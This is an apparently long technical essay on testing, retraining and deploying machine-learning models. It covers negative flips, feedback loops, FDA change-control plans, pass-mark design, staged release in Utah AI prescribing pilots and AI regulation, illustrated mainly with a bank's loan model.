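The test results for whichever candidate the bank releases apply only to that version. If the bank freezes the model, the results still describe the model in use, but the model may become less accurate as borrowers change. Retraining it on recent loans will probably restore its accuracy, but will also produce a different model that nobody has tested. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired once the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. The new training data is also a risk, because someone may have tampered with it and because the old model's decisions determined which borrowers are in it.

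### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue that reducing negative flips can matter as much in practice as reducing overall error.

Suppose a hospital replaces a model that reads 100,000 scans a year. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 3% of cases flip from right to wrong.

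| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 87,000 | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| Old model wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 92,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |

The gain in accuracy is the 5% of cases that became right minus the 3% that became wrong. The hospital can't work out either number from the two accuracy figures alone, because anywhere from none to all of the new model's 8,000 errors could be negative flips. It has to run both models on the same scans to count them.

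Negative flips matter most when people have learned where a model tends to fail. Suppose the hospital's radiologists catch 80% of the old model's 10,000 errors, so 2,000 get through. After the update, they still catch 80% of the 5,000 errors that both models make, which leaves 1,000. But the 3,000 new errors are in cases where the radiologists had learned to trust the model. If they catch none of these, 4,000 errors get through, twice as many as before, even though the new model is more accurate. On these assumptions, the update lets more errors through whenever the radiologists catch more than 40% of the familiar ones. This effect should shrink as they get to know the new model, and the hospital can speed this up by showing them which kinds of scan the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

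Retraining causes some flips even if the data hasn't changed. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers disagreed on about a quarter of ordinary photographs. Their accuracy was nearly equal, so replacing one copy with the other could cause negative flips on up to 12% of photographs. The bank can measure this effect by retraining its model on the old data with different random starting numbers. If retraining on new data causes no more flips than retraining on the old data did, the new data probably isn't the cause.

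Yan and colleagues propose a training method, Focal Distillation, that makes the new model match the old one mainly on examples the old one got right. They found that combining several networks to serve as the old model reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy. A drawback for a lender is that the old model's correct decisions can become outdated. It may have been right to approve construction workers three years ago but be wrong to approve them now, so the lender should count negative flips on recent loans.

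A bank comparing a new model with an old one should weigh their errors by cost. Suppose the new model approves 500 good borrowers whom the old one refused, but also approves 60 defaulters whom the old one refused. It makes 440 fewer errors. But if refusing a good borrower costs the bank 1 unit and a default costs 10, the new model saves 500 units and loses 600, so it costs the bank 100 units more than the old one.

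An attack that failed against the old model in a particular case may also succeed against the updated one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. Manipulation might overturn 4% of refusals both before and after an update, but for different applicants. Any fraud checks the bank built around the old weaknesses would then miss the new ones.

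### Feedback loops in retraining

The bank doesn't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, so if it retrains on its own loans, a little bad luck can permanently exclude a whole group. Suppose warehouse workers have a true default risk of 6%, but three of the 25 who received loans defaulted, or 12%. The retrained model puts the group above the 9% cut-off, so the bank refuses everyone in it. No more warehouse workers enter the data, so the estimate stays at 12% however often the bank retrains. With 25 loans and a true risk of 6%, three or more defaults occur about 19% of the time.

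Underestimating risk tends to correct itself. If the true risk is 12% and the model's estimate is 6%, the bank lends to the next 200 warehouse workers and sees about 24 defaults when it expected 12. Because overestimates are less likely to be corrected, the model is likely to become too strict with small groups over many rounds of retraining.

In a hospital, useful alarms can distort the training data for the next model. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with certain signs would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags all 100, doctors treat them, and only ten deteriorate. The records now show a 10% risk for patients with those signs. A model retrained on these records, without information about the treatment, may stop raising the alarm. If doctors then stop treating such patients early, the share who deteriorate will return to 40%.

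The bank can weaken its own feedback loop if it chooses at random which applicants just above the cut-off receive the test loans. If it accepts one in 20 of these applicants, it can count each loan 20 times in training, so that the loans also represent the similar people it refused.

### Five ways to keep a model up to date

Freezing the model and monitoring it preserves all the test evidence and gives staff time to learn the model's weak spots. This works well for tasks that change slowly, such as predicting deaths in the Hong Kong hospitals, where a ten-year-old model ranked patients nearly as well as a new one. The bank still needs a fallback for when the model breaks a limit, such as sending applications to loan officers.

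**Recalibrate only.** The bank keeps the model and corrects its stated probabilities, usually with two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

For the recession that doubles everyone's odds of default, the correction is a = ln 2 and b = 1. Every changed decision then goes from approval to refusal, and the bank can list them all. As long as b is positive, the order of applicants stays the same. Estimating two numbers also takes far less data than retraining. But recalibration can't correct the order if it is wrong, for instance because construction workers have become less likely to default than office workers.

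**Retraining on a yearly schedule** is easy to plan and audit. However, it causes negative flips even in years when borrowers haven't changed, and if they change just after an update, the model stays out of date for almost a year.

**Retraining when the model breaks a limit** avoids needless updates, but there may be too little new data to learn from. If the bank has 24,000 loans from before a change and 2,000 from after it, 92% of the training data reflects the old conditions. At a default rate of 3%, the 2,000 new loans alone would include only about 60 defaults.

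**Continuous updating** adapts fastest, and it can suit tasks where outcomes arrive within hours and a single error does little harm, such as choosing which advertisement to show. It suits lending badly, because a model that changed every night would go through 365 versions before the bank learned whether a borrower had repaid within a year. Nobody would have time to inspect new records for tampering either. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change to a self-modifying system as a new version that has to qualify again, with a person confirming the consequential changes. This effectively turns continuous updating into very frequent retraining.

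The bank's best default is to freeze the model and monitor it. If the model still ranks applicants well but misstates their risk, the bank can recalibrate it. The bank should retrain the model if the ranking deteriorates or the results for one group break a limit, and in any case before the two-year approval runs out.

### Which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change is safest but sometimes unnecessary. The bank can skip a test if it can explain why the change couldn't affect the result. For example, recalibration with a positive b can't alter the AUROC because it keeps applicants in the same order, but it can affect the manipulation search because different applicants are now close to the cut-off.

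| Change | Tests to run before release |
|---|---|
| Recalibration or a new cut-off | Calibration, default rate and cost on the latest loans; stress tests; manipulation search; list of changed decisions |
| Retraining with the same fields | All three pass marks; negative flips, overall and by group; inspection of the new training records |
| New field on the form | Everything required for retraining; the field missing or mistyped; a new threat model that includes it |
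| New supplier of credit records | Comparison of old and new records for the same people; fault injection; a silent run |
| Wider operating envelope | All three pass marks on cases from the added group |
| New language model, instructions or tools for reading payslips | Repeated readings; reworded instructions and tool faults; hidden instructions; negative flips |

When part of a system changes, at least one test should run the whole system, from the application form to the final decision, because testing only the changed part can miss failures. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

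Running both versions on the same cases also gives a more precise comparison. Suppose that among 2,000 test cases, 100 become right and 60 become wrong, a net gain of 40. The standard error of that gain is roughly the square root of the number of cases that changed, √160, or about 13 cases. The gain is therefore about 3.2 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. If the bank had tested each version on a different set of 2,000 cases, the same accuracies would have been only 2.2 standard errors apart.

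Some test cases should stay the same for every update, including applications the bank's rules forbid and failures it has already repaired. The rest should be new, because developers who use the same test set for version after version will gradually fit their models to it.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for future changes when they apply for approval of the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how it will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one.

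FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). An earlier edition (2024) divides the testing protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Both editions are non-binding recommendations, but US law exempts changes from a new application if they follow an approved plan. Other countries may adopt similar systems. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so.

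In March 2026 the FDA cleared Contour ProtégéAI+ together with a plan of this kind. The software, made by MIM Software, outlines organs on medical scans for clinicians to review and correct, for example when planning radiotherapy. According to the clearance documents in *Contour ProtégéAI+* (2026), a record kept by the consultancy Innolitics, the plan covers five kinds of change. The company may add models for two common types of scan, add models for a third type from certain machines, reuse existing models on that third type, retrain on better data, and retrain using a network design that the FDA has already cleared.

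After retraining, each organ's outline must pass at least two of three tests before release:

- The average distance between the software's outline and the correct one is below 3 millimetres, and is not meaningfully worse than in the latest released version.
- The overlap between the two outlines is above a threshold for that organ, and is not meaningfully worse than in the latest released version.
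- Users give the outline an average of at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means that it needs minor edits but still saves time.

The overlap measure, called the Dice score, is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The company must also check how much redrawing the whole set of outlines needs, and compare results by age, sex, scanner, institution and use of contrast dye. When it releases an update, it sends customers notes on the changes and cautions, so they can decide whether to install it.

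Testing each update against both a fixed threshold and the latest version is sensible. If the company only compared each version with the one before, five updates that each lost 0.04 could lower a Dice score from 0.85 to 0.65 without any single comparison looking alarming. For organs that the software already outlines, the plan limits this decline by taking the fixed threshold from previously published performance.

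The rule that a model needs to pass only two of three tests is weaker. In the tests for the March clearance, which used the same rule, users rated the outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, only 2.6 on average, but it still qualified because it passed the other two tests. A retrained model could do worse on overlap and still pass. The comparisons also use averages, so they could miss negative flips on unusual patients unless one of the subgroup checks happens to catch them.

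The clearance letter requires the company to submit a new application if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA approves the tests in advance, but the company runs them and judges the results.

A bank could write a similar plan for its own risk committee. The plan might allow the bank to retrain the model each year on the latest three years of loans, using the same fields, provided the new model meets all three pass marks and no more than 1% of cases are negative flips. Any other change would need a full review. The plan should also expire, because the bank can't foresee every way borrowers will change.

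### Models that change without the user's action

The bank's payslip reader depends on a language model that runs on a provider's computers, so the provider can change the model without the bank's involvement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented an early example in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Both models also made more formatting mistakes when writing code. A formatting change alone could cause the bank's software to reject a correct reading, for example if a new version returns "2,400 per month" instead of "2400".

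Those models are long out of date, but newer versions can still be worse in some respects. In the Princeton study of agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Kelly and colleagues found that providers still redirect requests to newer models.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises device makers to negotiate notice of changes and version pinning, which keeps requests going to one fixed version. The bank should ask for the same, plus a period in which the old and new versions are both available so that it can compare them. Retesting a payslip reader is quick because the bank already knows the correct incomes.

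The contract may not cover every change, so the bank can also rerun a fixed set of payslips every night. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether nightly tests would be enough to catch a provider's unannounced changes. Comparing each payslip with its own past results makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the reader has a 2% chance of misreading any payslip in the set, independently each night. The chance that it misreads a given payslip three nights in a row is 0.02³, or eight in a million. With 250 payslips, that would happen by chance about once in 500 nights, so three consecutive errors on a payslip that the reader used to get right are good evidence of a change. The test can only detect changes that affect how the reader reads the payslips in the set.

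Regulators haven't settled how to handle these changes. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering options that range from keeping an internal record of a change to seeking approval before making it. The FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes to another company's model. Under one proposal, model developers could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file that device makers could refer to in their applications. Innolitics reports that the file could include commitments to announce updates, but the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

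Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap in the existing American quality rules, which require retesting when a maker changes a device's design, although a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. In its paper, the FDA suggests periodic retesting and clinician reviews of sample outputs, and asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Lenz has found the agency reluctant to make that trade in practice. The FDA's paper doesn't change any rules. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

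## Deciding whether to deploy

Once the bank has tested a version of its model, it has to use the results to decide whether to deploy it. It can average the scores on the three criteria or set a separate minimum for each. The two methods can favour different models.

| Model | Reliability | Stability | Resilience | Average | At least 70 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 92 | 44 | 77 | No |
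| B | 76 | 75 | 74 | 75 | Yes |

### Averages and separate pass marks

Model A has the higher average because it scores 36 points more on reliability and stability combined, and only 30 points less on resilience. Anyone who chooses by the average accepts that trade-off, often without noticing.

Deloitte's AI Qualify tool scores a model from 0 to 100 on each criterion, then merges the results into an overall robustness score, where "robustness" covers all three criteria. Deloitte uses this score to quickly compare a current model with its challengers, and successive versions of one model with each other. It also plots each version's robustness against its ordinary performance. A combined score is reasonable for such comparisons. If a change raises the total from 71 to 78, the developers know that it probably helped, and they can check the separate scores to see where.

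Deloitte's paper recommends rejecting a loan model with a very low resilience score for refused applications, because fraudsters could easily turn those refusals into approvals. This amounts to a pass mark separate from the total score, but the paper doesn't say what counts as very low. It also doesn't give the weights behind the total.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average for agents and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average hides rare disasters. They calculate safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. If an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and does something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks, its safety score is 0.99 and the average of all four is 0.8475. A harmless agent with the same other scores would average 0.85. At 1,000 tasks a day, that difference of 0.0025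 represents ten catastrophes a day.

The safety score needs a separate limit on the worst violations. A high-severity violation counts as 1 and a low-severity one as 0.25, so four trivial violations lower the score as much as one severe violation, such as deleting a database.

Equal weights are also a choice, and a small change to them can reverse the ranking. If resilience has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest equally, model A leads model B by 18 − 48w points, so B overtakes A if w rises from one third to above 37.5%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the right weights depend on the use. For example, they consider it valuable for an agent to repeat the same steps when someone has to audit its work, but less desirable in open-ended creative work.

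One way to base the weights on the stakes is to calculate an expected loss:

expected loss per case = Σ (share of cases) × (failure rate) × (cost of a failure)

Suppose the scores in the table are success rates, and that 97% of cases are ordinary, 2% involve stress and 1% involve an attack. If each ordinary or stress failure counts as a loss of 1, model A has the lower expected loss unless a successful attack causes a loss of more than about 63. For a film recommender, a successful attack is a nuisance, so A is the better choice. For a system that releases payments, a successful attack could cause thousands of times the loss of an ordinary error, so B is better. The calculation also understates A's expected loss, because attackers prefer easy targets and will attack A more often once they discover its weakness.

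An average score is defensible for tracking progress, or for choosing between models whose failures are small, reversible and measurable in the same unit. Separate pass marks are better if a failure could kill or ruin someone, or if a low score would attract attackers. For most high-stakes uses, it makes sense to apply the pass marks first and then rank the models that meet them by expected loss.

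Pass marks can also let a one-point shortfall outweigh much higher scores elsewhere. If the minimum is 70 on each measure, a model that scores 69, 95 and 95 fails, while one that scores 70 on everything passes. If the test has a margin of error of three points, a one-point difference means very little, so testers should be able to record a result as uncertain.

### The decision on the loan model

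Suppose the bank takes candidate B, the model it trained to resist manipulation and tuned carefully, and runs a final test on cases it hasn't used before.

| Criterion | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | At most 4% default in every quarter | Worst quarter: 60 of 2,000 (3%) | At most 3.7% | Passed |
| Stability | At most 6% default under each stress | Seasonal workers: 27 of 300 (9%); all other conditions met | At least 6.4% | Missed in one condition |
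| Resilience | Manipulation overturns at most 5% of refusals | 20 of 500 (4%) | At most 5.8% | Uncertain |

The bank could refuse to release the model, but to judge that option it has to know how well its existing process works. If existing decisions cost 0.30 per applicant and the model's decisions cost 0.22, keeping the old process costs the bank an extra 800 for every 10,000 applicants. If the existing process cost only 0.20, the bank would have no financial reason to replace it, even with a model that met every pass mark. Refusal is the right choice if a failure could be catastrophic, or if the bank can't tell in advance which cases the model will get wrong.

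Here the bank knows which cases are the problem. The 300 approved borrowers came from a test of 500 seasonal workers. The model refused the other 200, of whom 27 defaulted and 173 repaid. Counting the approved borrowers who defaulted as well as the good borrowers it refused, the model was wrong about 200 of the 500, or 40%. The bank can compare three ways of handling this group, with a refused good borrower costing 1 and a default costing 10.

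| Who decides on seasonal workers | Cost per 100 applicants |
|---|---|
| The model | 89 |
| Nobody: the bank refuses them all | 89 |
| A loan officer, at 0.5 per review including the officer's mistakes | 50 |

The best option is to have a loan officer, rather than the model, assess seasonal workers. Refusing them all would cost the bank as much as letting the model decide, and would deny loans to 446 people who would have repaid. The 0.5 figure is an assumption that the bank should check by giving loan officers the same 500 files with the outcomes hidden.

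The software has to recognise seasonal workers to enforce the narrower envelope. The bank can add a question about seasonal work to the form and use the answer only to route the application, which leaves the model unchanged. Some applicants may hide seasonal work to get a faster decision, so the bank should check all applicants' answers against their payslips.

Adding human review for every applicant would be wasteful. At 0.5 per review, it would cost 5,000 per 10,000 applicants, compared with 2,200 if the model decides alone. Review can also miss more errors than expected, because an officer who sees the model's recommendation may just agree with it. The bank can measure this by including some recommendations it knows are wrong. If officers correct only 15 of 50, their review catches 30% of such errors.

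Collecting more evidence won't help with seasonal workers, because the test already shows with 95% confidence that their default rate is above the limit. More evidence could settle the question about resilience, though. The manipulation search doesn't depend on whether applicants repaid, so the bank can run it on 3,000 old refused applications it hasn't used before. The search would take less than two hours.

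The bank should judge this test on its own, without adding the earlier 500 cases, because it decided to run the test after seeing the result from those cases. To be 95% confident that the true rate of overturned refusals is below 5%, the bank can allow at most 130 in this test. A model with a true rate of 4% would pass about 84% of the time.

Suppose manipulation overturns 117 refusals, or 3.9%. The model passes, and the bank can release it for everyone except seasonal workers. If manipulation had overturned 140, the bank would have had to strengthen the model or its checks and test again. Raising the pass mark to 6% at that point would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance.

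### The written argument and when it expires

The bank should write down why it believes the model is fit for use, so that someone who wasn't involved can challenge the reasoning. The core of this document is a list of claims, each with its evidence, its main weakness and the conditions under which it expires.

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness | Expires if |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4% of approved loans default within a year | Eight quarters of later loans; at most 60 defaults in 2,000 | All eight quarters come from one period of economic history | More than 65 of 2,000 default, or two years pass |
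| At most 6% default under each listed stress | Stress tests, without seasonal workers | The simulated recession raises everyone's risk by the same factor | Unemployment leaves the approved range of 3% to 9% |
| Easy changes overturn at most 5% of refusals | Full search on 3,000 refused applications | The search doesn't cover forged payslips | The form changes, or staff discover a new kind of fraud |
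| The software sends seasonal workers to an officer | 299 test applications, all routed correctly | Some applicants may hide seasonal work | Routing software changes, or one routing error occurs |

The document should also identify the exact model version, define what counts as a default, describe the operating envelope and list the options the bank rejected. It should include results that counted against release, such as the failure on seasonal workers, and any objections from staff. If someone on the risk committee thinks the recession test was too mild, their reasons will be useful to whoever reviews the model next year.

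Each expiry condition needs a consequence and a person responsible for carrying it out. If unemployment reaches 9.5%, for example, a named manager has to send applications to loan officers until the bank has repeated the stress tests. Otherwise staff may notice that the approval has lapsed and keep using the model anyway.

For a system that acts on its surroundings or keeps a memory, Pan and colleagues recommend also assessing whether people can recover from its mistakes and keep control of it. If the bank let an agent change customers' records, it would have to show that staff can stop the agent and undo its changes.

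Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the bank gives each of the four claims a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm if the written argument turns out to be wrong. In October 2026 the digital health company Nolla Health began a one-year staged pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, based on photographs and a medical history. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. If physicians find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate at the end of each of the first two stages.

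| Patients | Physician's role | Upper limit on the error rate if no errors are found |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every prescription after the AI has issued it | About 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would extend it to roughly the 600th and lower the limit to about 0.5%.

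During the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already be using the medicine by the time a physician notices the mistake, so review can only limit how long the harm continues and how many other patients it affects. Weekly sampling will miss most individual errors but can reveal that the system has become worse. If the error rate rises to 2% and physicians check 20 cases a week, they have a 33% chance of seeing an error in a given week and will wait about three weeks on average to see the first one.

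These limits apply only to errors that a physician would recognise. If the photographs don't show an important symptom, the physician may miss it too. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also agree too readily. The test would be more informative if physicians wrote their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's.

The first 500 patients provide almost no evidence about very rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 had a dangerous reaction, the chance of seeing even one case among 500 would be only about 5%. The pilot deals with this mainly by limiting how serious a mistake can be. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, severe cases go to a doctor, and patients have weekly check-ins. A system that prescribed heart medication would need far more evidence before physicians stopped approving each prescription in advance.

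The legal agreement works much like an operating envelope. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months, and only for the service in the company's proposal. All parties must sign any amendment to the proposal. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement of the technology, and it bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. According to KSL, the company sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but the article gives no error rate.

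Neither KSL nor Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, mentions how many errors would stop the acne pilot from moving to the next stage. Counting patients isn't enough, because a system could reach its 100th patient after making ten mistakes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes another Utah pilot that has explicit limits. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, then on more than 99% of the next 1,000. After that, they review monthly samples.

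The first limit allows four disagreements in 250. With four, the state could be 95% confident only that the true disagreement rate was below about 3.6%, and a system with a true rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time. The second limit allows nine disagreements in 1,000, which would put the true rate below about 1.6% at the same confidence level. The limits are therefore less strict than they appear, but they do stop a clearly inadequate system.

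Utah is also piloting an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic has to show safety in the first phase before starting the second, as the state explained to its medical licensing board in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). During the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A system with a true agreement rate of 91% would almost never meet a 98% minimum. But the sample was small, and a disagreement doesn't always mean the AI's choice would have harmed the patient. The physicians also work for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review.

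The bank can deploy the model in similar stages. An officer can quickly check whether the model approved a forbidden application or sent a seasonal worker to the wrong place, but the bank won't know the default rate for a year. Until then, it should limit how much it lends through the model.

If the bank caps the first stage at 500 loans and 20% of them default, it loses 1,000 on the defaults and earns 400 on the rest, for a net loss of 600. The risk committee can decide beforehand whether the bank could absorb that loss. Before moving to the next stage, the bank could require no forbidden approvals, no routing errors and no more early missed payments than in its past tests.

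### Official rules and who sets the thresholds

The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

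If the bank puts its model into service before December 2027, it may benefit from a grace period that lasts until the model's design changes significantly. It is unclear from the regulation's explanation of the grace period whether yearly retraining counts as a significant change, so the bank shouldn't rely on being exempt for long.

Two draft standards cover the parts of the Act closest to the three criteria. The comment period for prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, closed on 6 January 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute, which is adopting the same text. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and publication is forecast for January 2027. In this draft, CEN-CENELEC includes a clause on acceptance criteria and lets a provider use alternative measures if a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided that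 the provider justifies them in writing.

These standards take full legal effect only after the European Commission has reviewed each one and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system meeting the standard satisfies the corresponding legal requirements, and have to prove otherwise if they disagree. If prEN 18282 is published on schedule, the Commission will have less than 11 months to review and list it before the rules apply to lenders.

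In the United States, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for designing evaluations (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October. An organisation starts from its own goals and builds an assessment in four stages, choosing tests that produce data on the qualities it wants to measure. The method is meant to suit everything from statistical models to agents, so organisations set their own thresholds.

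NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers testing language models with automated benchmarks and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every goal of an evaluation. The Australian government's *Statement 28* requires stress tests but doesn't specify how long they should last or what result is good enough.

Bank supervisors take a similar approach. The American guidance on model risk, SR 11-7 (2011), and the British supervisory statement SS1/23 (2023) both call for independent validation and oversight by senior management, but neither sets a maximum error rate for a lending model. A bank should check for later revisions before relying on either.

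Numerical thresholds are more common where a regulator deals with a single product. Examples include the Utah pilot, with its 98% and 99% limits, and the FDA's approved plan for retraining organ-outlining software. General rules cover too many uses for one number to suit them all. The AI Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, but no article sets a required level.

If no official threshold exists, the organisation responsible for the model's decisions must set one. At the bank, this should be done by a risk committee that can refuse release, rather than by the developers, who want their model to pass. The committee should also hear from people who can speak for applicants, because the bank's figures include only its own losses. The bank sets the loss from refusing a good borrower at 1, but that borrower may have to go without a car they need for work. If the committee raised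 this figure to 3, the cut-off that minimises expected cost would rise from a default risk of about 9% to about 23%. The bank would then approve many people it now refuses, and would probably have to charge more interest or accept less profit to cover the extra defaults.
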